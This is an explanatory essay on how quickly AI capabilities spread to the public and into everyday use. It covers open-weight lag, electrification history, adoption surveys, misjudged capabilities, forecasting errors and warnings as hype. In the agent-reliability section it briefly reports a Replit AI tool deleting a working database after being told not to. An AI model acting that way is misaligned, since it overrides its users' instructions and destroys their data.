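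If the reports about Q* were right, some of OpenAI's staff feared a method that the company kept secret but that anyone could download 14 months later. Their fear may have been premature rather than baseless, since the models that now build exploits also reason at length. But the ability to solve school mathematics was very weak evidence of a threat to humanity.

### What could make the lag longer

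Leading AI companies now publish much less than they used to. OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and training methods in 2019, but disclosed almost none of this about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues expect such secrecy to concentrate new methods in the leading companies. Secrecy did little to slow the copying of o1, whose basic idea was easy to guess, but a method that depends on many small details would be harder to reproduce.

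Companies can also try to stop distillation. Distilling R1 takes about 4 billion tokens, according to Epoch AI, or 400,000 answers of 10,000 tokens each. Someone who spreads those requests over many accounts may be hard to tell from ordinary customers. Reserving the best model for selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, is more effective because rivals cannot query it, but it also keeps the capability from honest users. Followers would still make some progress without distillation, since reasoning models also need a great deal of their own trial and error.

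A shortage of compute may be harder to get around. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. It also estimates that a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. American export controls limit which chips Chinese companies can buy, though they can smuggle some or rent computing abroad. Tang Jie, who runs Z.ai, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

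In the example with distillation and growing budgets, each doubling of the leader's spending advantage adds about three and a half months to followers' lag. If followers' budgets stopped growing, each doubling would add nearly eight months. Leaders may also increase their lead by using their best models to speed up their research.

Public access also depends on at least one capable developer continuing to publish weights. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 but launched Muse Spark in April 2026 only as a closed service. Baidu, by contrast, gave up its commitment to closed models after R1. If the leading Chinese companies stopped publishing their weights, the public would wait longer for new capabilities, even if those companies stayed just as close to the frontier.

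Finally, new capabilities may be expensive to use. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that much recent progress comes from letting models think for longer, which customers pay for with every use. Training, by contrast, is a one-off cost that a company can spread over all its customers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that these costs are real but may not last, because the price of a fixed capability falls so fast. If the price fell 40-fold a year, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost $25 in a year. At the slowest rate Epoch AI measured, it would cost about $110. Most people would wait for the lower price, but a criminal who expects to steal far more than $1,000 would not need to.

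## Why everyday use comes later than access

By January 2025 anyone could download a reasoning model nearly as good as OpenAI's o1, but few people used such models. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) reports that almost a year after reasoning models came to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. Use rose sharply with GPT-5, which switched between models automatically. Until then, people had to know that a slower, better model existed, choose it, and decide that its answer was worth the wait.

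### The S-shaped curve

The share of people using a new technology usually follows an S-shaped curve. It rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches a ceiling. The simplest version is the logistic curve:

yearly rise in the share using it = r × share using it × share not yet using it

Here r sets the overall speed. If r is 0.5 and 2% of people use the technology, the share rises by about 1 percentage point a year. At 50% it rises by 12.5 points a year, and at 98% by about 1 point again.

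The curve has this shape partly because people learn from each other. Adoption is slow at the start, when there are few users to learn from, and slows again near the end, when few people are left to teach. Falling cost produces a similar curve because people's needs differ. When the price is high, only the few people who need the technology badly adopt it. As the price drops, the technology becomes worthwhile for the large group with moderate needs, and finally for people who hardly need it.

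Narayanan and Kapoor recall that in the 1990s a PC cost too much at first, so people tried the internet at work or at a friend's house. By the time they could afford their own connection, they had some practice and there were more websites to visit.

Early growth is a poor predictor of where adoption will level off. The social network Threads gained its first users at least as fast as ChatGPT did, but Narayanan and Kapoor call it "something of a dud".

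### How electric motors reached the factory floor

Economists often compare AI with electricity, partly because good records of electrification exist. The figures below show electric motors' share of the power that drove machines in American factories. They come from David (2000), *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, and Devine (1983), *From Shafts to Wires*. The last column gives values from a logistic curve drawn through the 1899 and 1929 figures.

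| Year | Electric share of factory drive | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 0.5% | 1% |
| 1899 | about 5% | 5% |
| 1904 | 11% | 10% |
| 1909 | 25% | 18% |
| 1920 | about half | 50% |
| 1929 | 78% | 78% |

The curve is a rough fit, but on it, going from 10% to 90% takes about 31 years. Homes were no quicker to start. David (1990) notes that only 3% of American homes had electric lighting in 1899.

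Before electricity, a single steam engine or water wheel usually drove a whole factory. It turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of each floor, and leather belts carried the motion to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop an entire building.

The first owners to buy electric motors generally kept all of this and replaced only the engine. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. From the 1890s some factories used several motors, each turning a short shaft for one group of machines. This typically cut coal use by 20–25%. But fuel for power was only about 0.5–3% of production costs, so even the largest savings lowered total costs by less than 1%.

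The larger gain came from giving each machine its own motor, called unit drive. Owners could then place machines in the order of the work and run cranes overhead where the shafts had been. The US Government Printing Office found room for forty more presses in the same building. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised manufacturers' reports that output often rose by 20–30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and workers. These manufacturers had chosen to buy motors and were pleased with them, so the average factory may have gained less.

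Unit drive was expensive to install. Separate motors for a group of machines often needed five to seven times the total capacity of one motor driving the whole group, because each had to handle its own machine's heaviest load. To get the full benefit, an owner also had to rearrange the factory or build a new one. In a passage quoted in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, David attributes much of the delay to how unprofitable it was to replace steam- and water-powered factories that still worked. A shoe factory in Maine was still using electricity to turn its old shafts in 1962.

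In the index that Devine uses, output per hour of work in American manufacturing rose 12% from 1909 to 1919 and 72% from 1919 to 1929. David found that the move to unit drive was strongly associated with the surge of the 1920s, though other changes may have contributed. The surge came about forty years after Edison opened his first power stations. Devine nevertheless considers the shift to electric power perhaps the fastest and most complete energy transition of its time.

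### Four stages, each with its own speed limit

Narayanan and Kapoor, who reviewed the election deepfakes of 2024, apply this history to AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect large effects, but they expect them to take decades because a new AI method has to pass through four stages before it changes an economy. The table is based on Narayanan's slides for a World Bank talk.

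| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding around popular ideas |
| Innovation, or making products | An AI code editor | Uplift studies | The gap between doing a task once and doing it reliably |
| Adoption by people and firms | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys | Learning, habits and safety |
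| Adaptation of organisations and society | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Reorganisation, laws and norms |

Self-driving cars are Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of slow innovation. AlphaZero was able to learn chess in a few hours by playing against itself because losing a game harms no one. Developers of self-driving cars also improve their programs through practice, but a mistake on the road can kill someone, so they could expand each round of testing only a little beyond the last. The work took more than two decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays wherever errors have serious consequences and a computer cannot simulate the job.

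A review of about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting what they will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, found that most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. One reason for using simple methods is that complex models can fail in ways that testing misses. The health software company Epic sold a program to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions in testing relied partly on diagnoses doctors had already made.

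Adaptation can take the longest because nobody can do it alone. Narayanan and Kapoor cite air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

The forecast of decades is presented as the median outcome, without probabilities. It doesn't depend on AI research slowing down. Suppose, hypothetically, that invention and innovation take two years each, adoption takes five and adaptation takes fifteen, for a total of 24 years. If invention became instantaneous, the total would still be 22.

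### How many people use AI, and how much

In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5–3.5% of all work hours. In a 40-hour week, that is an average of 12 to 84 minutes per worker. The study behind these figures estimated that this use raised labour productivity by 0.125–0.875%, in effect assuming that people got about 25% more done while using AI.

By May 2026, 62% of Americans were using generative AI, according to *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, a Stanford Digital Economy Lab page that collects surveys. Nearly 90% of users said they used it every week, but only about a quarter used it every day. That would be about 55% of Americans using it weekly and 15% daily.

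Two of the three surveys of AI use at work that Stanford follows show a continued rise towards 50% of workers, while the third shows a fall. All three rely on people recognising that they are using AI, so they can miss the use of AI features built into other software.

Firms expect little change in how many of them use AI. Between May and July 2026, researchers surveyed senior executives in seven countries. Adoption was highest in the United States and lowest in Mexico and South Africa. On balance, only 4% of firms expected to start using AI over the next three years. Firms in most of these countries expected to use less generative AI but more of other kinds, especially robots, autonomous vehicles and machine learning for data processing. Executives may forecast poorly when a technology changes this quickly. The adoption figures also don't distinguish a firm that drafts a few emails with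 AI from one that has rebuilt its accounts department around it.

What people use AI for matters as much as how often they use it. The American Medical Association found that a majority of doctors used AI, but that figure includes software that types up dictated notes. Only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

### Faster than the PC, depending on the measure

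By the usual measure, AI has spread faster than the personal computer. Generative AI reached 40% of American adults within two years of the first mass-market product, while PCs reached 20% within three. Narayanan and Kapoor object that PCs were expensive while chatbots can be free, and that people who bought PCs may have used them for many more hours.

They also reject the comparison in a popular chart, which shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months, much sooner than Facebook, Netflix or Spotify. Facebook was of little use until a user's friends had joined, Netflix charged a subscription, and Spotify at first required an invitation. The chart also stops too early, because a year later ChatGPT had apparently grown to only 200 million users.

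The comparison with electricity also depends on the measure. If the 2024 and 2026 surveys are comparable, the share of Americans using AI is moving up its S-curve more than three times as fast as electric motors did. But the figures for motors measure the share of work done by electricity, and the closest equivalent for AI is its share of working hours. By that measure, AI in 2024 was about where electric motors were in the 1890s. The share has probably risen since, as AI has become able to do longer tasks.

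By David's figures, computers' share of the services that American businesses got from their equipment rose from about 0.5% to 38% in 18 years, whereas electric motors took 25 years to make the same climb in factories. David warns that the two measures don't quite match, because the computer figures count improvements in quality. Even so, computers took nearly two decades, although businesses didn't have to rebuild factories to install them.

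### Whether AI will break the pattern

AI needs no new wiring, so developers can give a new model to everyone with an internet connection on the same day. For this reason, *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to the essay, argues that AI has more in common with search engines, social media and smartphones, which came into wide use within years. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant release removes one source of delay, but think it has made the overall process only slightly faster. People still have to learn what the tool is good for and change how they work.

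Adopting AI seems to be like adopting a search engine for some uses and like rebuilding a factory for others. Someone can start asking a chatbot questions in an afternoon, but a company that wants AI to handle its insurance claims has to decide who checks the decisions, who pays for the mistakes and what its staff will do instead.

*Lab vs. Life*, a sympathetic summary of the essay, raises the possibility that AI could do the adapting itself. Factories had to change to suit the motor, but a sufficiently capable AI agent might fit into an existing job the way a new employee does. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so AI would have to learn it separately in each workplace, and privacy rules may limit what information it can access.

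The critics' best evidence comes from programming. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor judged AI's effect on software engineering to be modest, and stressed how much code people still had to write by hand. That assessment now looks badly dated. A year later, according to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had written about 90% of its own code, and some companies wrote very little by hand. But programmers can test code quickly and undo most mistakes, and many of them already liked new tools, while hospitals and courts have none of these advantages.

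*Lab vs. Life* also suggests that a few bold companies could adopt AI quickly and drive out the cautious ones, as Uber did by ignoring taxi laws. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the opposite happened with self-driving cars. Uber was lax about safety and had to sell its self-driving unit, and Cruise, another aggressive developer, lost its licence, while the more careful Waymo took the lead. They concede that social media went differently, because it is hard to prove that a particular feed harmed a particular person. Reckless companies may therefore succeed in businesses where victims can't trace the harm.

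The most important objection may be that AI could speed up its own development. Narayanan and Kapoor think most of the delay would remain, because a better model cannot by itself change a law, finish a drug trial or persuade a cautious manager. They admit they are more likely to be wrong if AI does learn to improve itself. In the 24-year example, faster invention saved only two years because the other stages stayed the same length. A much more reliable model could shorten those stages too, because it would need less checking and less staff training.

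### Attackers do not have to wait for everyone else

Slow adoption protects against accidents. A hospital that has not installed a faulty program cannot harm patients with it, and regulators can learn from the hospitals that installed it first.

The delay between access and everyday use gives much less protection against deliberate misuse, because an attacker can skip most of the stages. Other people have already invented the method, and a rough script will do in place of a finished product. A gang can decide on its own to adopt the method, with no regulator, insurer or works council to satisfy. Reliability also matters less, since an attacker can keep trying if failures have few consequences.

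Suppose ten of 1,000 criminal groups adopt a new AI tool for attack, and ten of 1,000 hospitals adopt it for defence. A survey would find the same 1% adoption on both sides. But if each of the ten groups attacks 50 randomly chosen hospitals a year, on average 495 of the 500 attacks will hit a hospital without the new defence.

Attackers face other obstacles. Criminals' slow response to GLM-5.3 suggested that habit holds them back too, and in biology a lack of laboratory skill stopped most novices even with AI. But these obstacles have to be measured separately for each kind of attack, and low adoption among ordinary firms is not evidence that they exist.

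Narayanan and Kapoor want defences against misuse that do not depend on slow adoption. They argue that the main ones should sit outside the model, because a model often lacks information about what a request is for. The same persuasive email could be used for marketing or phishing. They would rather improve email filters, find and repair flaws in software, and screen orders for the materials needed to make biological weapons. They also want defenders to have strong AI, and warn that restricting it could leave defenders worse off than determined attackers.

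However, many of these defences must go through the same slow stages as any other use of AI. If hospitals take years to adopt a new diagnostic program, they may take years to adopt a new security program too. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that institutions change slowly even when they clearly lose by waiting. This is a reason to sometimes delay a dangerous model's release, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, even if rivals will match it within months.

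Some defences can avoid most of the delay. An email provider can improve its filter for all its customers at once, and a browser maker can send out fixes automatically. OpenAI similarly got far more people to use reasoning models by having ChatGPT choose the model for them. Equipment that no supplier updates remotely is harder to protect. To replace an old scanner, a hospital has to find the money and a day when doctors can do without it.

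## Why people misjudge what AI can do: magic, hype and fear

People have to learn what a new tool is good for before they can use it well, and with AI they often guess wrong. Some trust a chatbot too much after a few good answers. Others see it make a simple mistake and expect too little of the next model.

### Who is keenest to use AI

Most people assume that those who know more about AI are keener to use it. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found that between 64% and 74% of people in each of four groups expected this, as they report in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*. All 36 senior executives they asked at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at more knowledgeable customers.

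Seven studies mostly found the opposite. In the five below, people took a multiple-choice test about AI and answered questions about using it. The last column is derived from the published statistics.

| Participants | What they were asked | Scale | Rise per question missed | Share of differences that knowledge explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 234 students | Would they use a chatbot for assignments? | 1–5 | 0.05 | 5% |
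| 401 online workers | How often had they used five kinds of AI tool? | 1–5 | 0.09 | 8% |
| 1,006 Americans, a representative sample | Would they prefer AI or a person for five tasks? | 1–7 | 0.10 | 10% |
| 1,000 online participants | How useful and trustworthy were AI products and companies? | 1–7 | 0.04 | 0.5% |
| 1,099 online workers | Would they prefer AI or a person for 26 tasks? | 1–7 | 0.05 | 4% |

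In the representative sample, people who answered ten fewer of the 25 questions correctly were about one point keener on AI. That is a noticeable difference, but test scores accounted for at most 10% of the variation in keenness between people.

Tully and colleagues also compared 27 countries. In countries that scored half as high on a measure of AI skills, about 6 percentage points more people agreed with favourable statements about AI. The gap falls to under 4 points after adjusting for differences in national development.

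The finding that people who knew less about AI had used more AI tools holds mainly for unfamiliar products. Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, reanalysed the 401 workers' answers and separated writing assistants such as ChatGPT from the other four tools, which included image generators and meditation apps. From the lowest to the highest test score, the predicted chance of never having used one of the other tools rose from 50% to 82%. For writing assistants it rose only from 27% to 35%, and whether that link was statistically significant depended on which other traits the analysis adjusted for.

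### Magical, less capable and more frightening

Tully and colleagues argue that people who know less about AI are keener on it because it seems magical to them. In their surveys, people who knew less agreed more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry". In the representative sample, this sense of magic accounted for roughly 10% to 30% of the link between low knowledge and keenness. That survey measured everything at once, so it can't establish that the sense of magic came before the keenness.

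The last of the seven studies tests the explanation in another way. People who knew less about AI were again keener on it for tasks that seem to need human qualities, but more knowledgeable people were keener on it for other tasks. This is what you would expect if the appeal comes from watching a machine do something that seems to require a person.

The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) reports that, among 1,000 online participants, people who knew less about AI rated it as less capable of tasks such as composing a song or driving a car. This contrasts with the paper's suggestion that advertising AI as magic may lead customers to overestimate it. People who knew less were also more afraid that AI would turn against humans or make them obsolete, yet they were, on average, more attracted to it. A survey that asks only whether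 people are for or against AI would miss this combination.

### Reading a mind into a program

In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that could imitate a psychotherapist. It looked for keywords in what a user typed and turned the user's words into a question. Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. The tendency to believe that a program has a mind is now called the ELIZA effect.

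According to a common explanation described in *Position* (2024), a paper criticising claims about human-level AI, people who can't see how a technology works interpret it using the model they know best, which is themselves. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) tested part of this explanation in a laboratory. Participants predicting an AI's choices leaned towards what they would have chosen themselves, about as strongly as when predicting other people's choices.

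This is good evidence that people use themselves as a guide to AI, but they can do that without believing the program has feelings. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) comes closer to the original idea. Its participants answered questions about 40 mental capacities that language models might have, and describing the models as companions changed the answers. So the effect depends partly on how companies and journalists describe a chatbot.

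### What works stops being called AI

The "AI effect", in which people think less of a task once a machine can do it, has the opposite influence on their judgement. The evidence is mostly anecdotal. Inouzhe Valdes's result fits it, because low knowledge predicted use best for the products that the fewest people had tried, perhaps because a familiar chatbot no longer seems magical. But he points out that nobody has yet measured whether people find some AI tools more magical than others. People can also label ordinary software as AI. For example, the survey he reanalysed counted Canva, a design service, and Headspace, a meditation app, as AI tools.

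After a machine succeeds at a task, it can be reasonable to decide that the task did not require general intelligence. Deep Blue played superb chess and could do nothing else, so people who had thought chess required general intelligence had good reason to change their minds. But it is a mistake to conclude that nothing important has happened. Anyone who discounts each task once a machine can do it will always find that AI has achieved very little.

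### Mysterious and accurate

*Enchanted Determinism: Power without Responsibility in Artificial Intelligence* (Campolo and Crawford, 2020) criticises the habit of claiming both that an AI system is more accurate than people and that nobody can fully explain how it works. Together, these claims are hard to challenge, because the accuracy gives the system authority and critics can't examine its reasoning. Campolo and Crawford fear that developers will take credit for a system's power but not the blame for its mistakes.

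The cases partly support this. Epic's sepsis program and some programs that read scans did worse in hospitals than their test results had suggested, so the claim of accuracy was weak. The mystery is real, since researchers still lack a full theory of why neural networks work so well. But it is a poor excuse, because the MASAI trial measured what AI did for breast screening without anyone having to explain the network.

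Enchanted determinism probably describes how developers present their systems better than it describes what the public believes. In Tully and colleagues' study, the people who found AI more magical because they knew less about it also thought it less capable.

### Why one good answer misleads

AI can often do a hard task but not an easier related one. People expect it to be like a person, who can almost certainly add if they can do advanced calculus. In an experiment described in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants expected an AI that was good at one task to be good at others, and kept expecting this after seeing evidence to the contrary.

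Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied this habit on a larger scale in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could change their estimate. They changed nothing for most randomly chosen pairs of questions, so Vafa and colleagues looked for pairs that did change people's minds and collected 18,972 examples.

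Some of the resulting expectations were badly wrong. People who saw a model work out an economics problem became more confident that it could do a sum with eight small numbers, but it got the sum wrong. In another example, the model tracked which footballer ended up in which position, then failed on an almost identical problem.

This can make a better model do worse in practice. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can only do arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not the simpler single-variable kind. Suppose a user has 100 questions of each of the three types. The user sees that the first model can only do arithmetic, gives it only those 100 questions and gets 100 right answers. The second model seems good at all mathematics, so the user gives it all 300 questions and gets 100 wrong answers, a third of the total.

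To compare real models, Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's expectations matched each one's answers:

score for a right answer = how much people trusted it

score for a wrong answer = α × how much people doubted it

α measures how much worse it is to trust a wrong answer than to doubt a right one. When the two errors mattered equally, GPT-4 had the best overall score of eight models (0.569). α is 99 for a user who relies on a model only when at least 99% sure it is right. At that setting, GPT-4 came last (0.379) and Alpaca, a much weaker model, came first (0.392).

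The difference at the cautious end is tiny, and the expectations came from a program trained to imitate the participants. The models are also several generations old, and people who use a chatbot daily can judge it on much more than one answer. The experiment shows how first impressions can mislead, which matters most for someone choosing a tool after a short demonstration.

People who overestimate an AI coding tool may waste time on things it can't do, according to *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025). The paper also cites a game in which players who judged their AI partner more accurately won more often.

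### How uneven the best models are

On 24 November 2026, Google researchers published *Humanity's First Exam*, a test of tasks that are easy for people (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Another asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions come in groups of four close variants.

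The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants of the same question. Some of that drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time will get four independent questions all right only 89% of the time. Weaker models did far worse. Kelly and colleagues highlight one that reached only 18.6%. People who have only used a cheap, fast model may therefore think much less of AI than people who pay for the best, and both groups may be right about the models they know.

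Kelly and colleagues chose questions to expose failures, starting each group from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries and where a wrong answer would look absurd. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how often models fail at easy tasks in general. The models' main weakness was in vision. Mistakes in seeing caused 73% of the wrong answers, and letting a model think for longer helped much less with pictures than with text.

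*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using tools such as a web browser or a booking system. The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They repeated each task five times, reworded the instructions and made some of the tools fail. Over 24 months the models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. Most handled a broken tool well, but many still did worse when the same request was reworded.

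The gain looks small partly because of how Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency. For each task, they take the share of tries that succeed, p, and calculate (2p − 1)². They want to separate reliability from ability, and this formula does so. A model that fails all five tries scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds. If its successor succeeds on four of the five, the score drops to 0.36, although most customers would prefer the successor.

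Their practical advice doesn't depend on the formula. An agent that succeeds nine times out of ten can be a good assistant if somebody checks its work, but can be unacceptable if its actions take effect immediately. They mention an AI tool from Replit that deleted a working database after being told not to.

### One mistake in a hundred

Small error rates matter more as tasks get longer. If a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and any failure ruins the whole task, then

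chance of finishing = pⁿ

With 99% success per step and 100 steps, this is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | almost 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Someone who watches a model complete ten steps without a mistake still has little idea how reliable it is at each step. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete all ten more often than not.

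The formula is too pessimistic for a model that notices its own mistakes. If the model catches and repairs nine out of ten, a 1% error rate per step effectively becomes 0.1%, and the chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Reducing the original error rate to 0.1% would have the same effect. An improvement of less than one percentage point per step can therefore look to a user like a sudden new ability, and forecasters might understandably miss it.

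### The opposite mistake

Forecasters missed a great deal. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. The table gives his main examples.

| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
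| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, in human working time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
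| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of AI researchers in late 2024) | September 2026 |

The general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts came closer but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they promised within six months generally took six to 18 months.

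Todd's own forecasts were higher than most but still too low, and he gives two reasons. He was unsure whether the faster progress of 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought a rise from 2% to 4% on a test was small. If progress doubles scores at that stage, a score of 10% would next rise to 20%, but he had expected about 12%.

Benchmarks tend to show fast progress because developers work to score well on them. Todd also chose which forecasts to discuss, and had argued since March 2025 that AI might advance very quickly. But the revenue figures don't depend on any test, and a median forecast that misses by 28 years is hard to dismiss.

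The forecasters underestimated what the best models could do but were right about how slowly AI would change the economy. Most of them, including Todd, expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and there has been none.

Overconfident users and underconfident forecasters may be making the same mistake, which is to judge AI as they would judge a person. Vafa and colleagues found that people were more likely to change their expectations after a wrong answer than after a right one, with predicted chances of 46% and 32%. An adult who couldn't count coffee mugs would be bad at mathematics, so a picture of a model miscounting them looks like proof that AI is overrated. Yet AI of this kind helped to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends a problem that had been open since 1859.

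### Warnings as advertising

When a company calls its product dangerous, it also implies that the product is powerful. Critics accused OpenAI of doing this with GPT-2 and Anthropic of doing it with Mythos Preview. The historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for a related habit, in which critics take a company's boasts at face value and turn them into fears. For example, someone who warns that an app controls people's minds has accepted the advertiser's claim that it works. *Any Sufficiently Transparent Magic* (2024) similarly argues that supposed critics often repeat developers' grandest claims, which lets developers present AI as both very powerful and beyond their control.

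The obvious reply is that Anthropic gave up two months of public sales of its best model, and its filters later blocked paying customers. A company that only wanted attention could have announced a frightening model and put it on sale the same day.

This reply is good but incomplete, because Anthropic's willingness to give something up doesn't establish its motive. Restricting access can make a product more desirable, and the company planned to charge its partners once their free use ended. Warnings may also impress investors, or encourage rules that large companies can afford to follow and small rivals cannot.

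The dangers a company chooses to warn about are better evidence. A warning that a model could help with hacking or biological weapons implies that the model is extraordinarily able, while a warning that it misreads signs does not. If a company only gave warnings of the first kind, that would support the charge of hype. Google published a test on which its own models make embarrassing mistakes, which is slight evidence against the charge, at least for Google.

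As with GPT-2, a company's motives don't show whether the danger is real. Vinsel's point is most useful to critics, who should check whether a system works before warning about the harm it would cause if it did.

### Panics that repeat

Another reason to doubt warnings is that people have feared many technologies before. In 2020 the psychologist Amy Orben described a cycle in these fears, drawing on worries about radio, television, video games and social media. People notice that a new technology is spreading among a group they consider vulnerable, usually children, and become alarmed. Politicians turn to scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from scratch instead of building on research into the previous technology, and their results come too slowly to guide policy. By then a newer technology has arrived, public attention moves to it, and the cycle begins again.

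Parts of this fit AI closely. The largest laboratory trial of AI help with biology tested models that developers had already replaced when the results came out. Alarm about fake videos before the 2024 elections repeated much of the 2019 alarm about machine-written text, although little of the harm feared in 2019 had occurred.

Other parts of Orben's account fit AI badly. The panics she describes began mostly with parents, newspapers and politicians, while many warnings about AI came from the people building it. Her cases also concern gradual effects on how children think and behave, which are very hard to measure, whereas researchers can test whether a flaw in a web browser lets an attacker in.

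The cycle describes how a society reacts, so it can't show that a particular fear is mistaken. Histories of panic also tend to leave out fears that proved right, such as those about lead in petrol, because people don't usually call them panics.

### When a precaution works

If a developer warns of a danger, takes precautions and nothing happens, the quiet period proves little about whether the danger was real, even though it makes the warning look foolish. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50% chance the danger is real. If it is real, the chance of serious harm within a year is 80% without precautions and 8% with them. If it is imaginary, nothing happens either way.

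After a quiet year without precautions, the chance that the danger was real is

(0.5 × 0.20) ÷ (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 1) = 17%

After a quiet year with precautions, it is

(0.5 × 0.92) ÷ (0.5 × 0.92 + 0.5 × 1) = 48%

A year without the feared harm is strong evidence that the fear was exaggerated, but only if nobody took precautions. Otherwise, the precautions may have prevented the harm, so the year gives almost no reason to dismiss the warning.

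The same reasoning lets bad forecasters always credit the precautions when a predicted disaster doesn't happen. One way to test that claim is to look at a time or place without the precautions, such as the period after OpenAI released the full GPT-2. Blocked attempts at misuse are also useful evidence. If a company's filters stop many serious attempts each month, the danger was probably real, but a filter that only ever stops students and biologists suggests that it is preventing little harm.

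Developers could make their warnings easier to judge by publishing in advance what they expect to happen with and without a precaution, and how likely they think each outcome is. A 10% chance of disaster can justify an expensive delay, but about nine out of ten warnings at that level should be followed by no disaster. If the developer never states the 10%, the public will count those warnings as false alarms and may ignore later ones.
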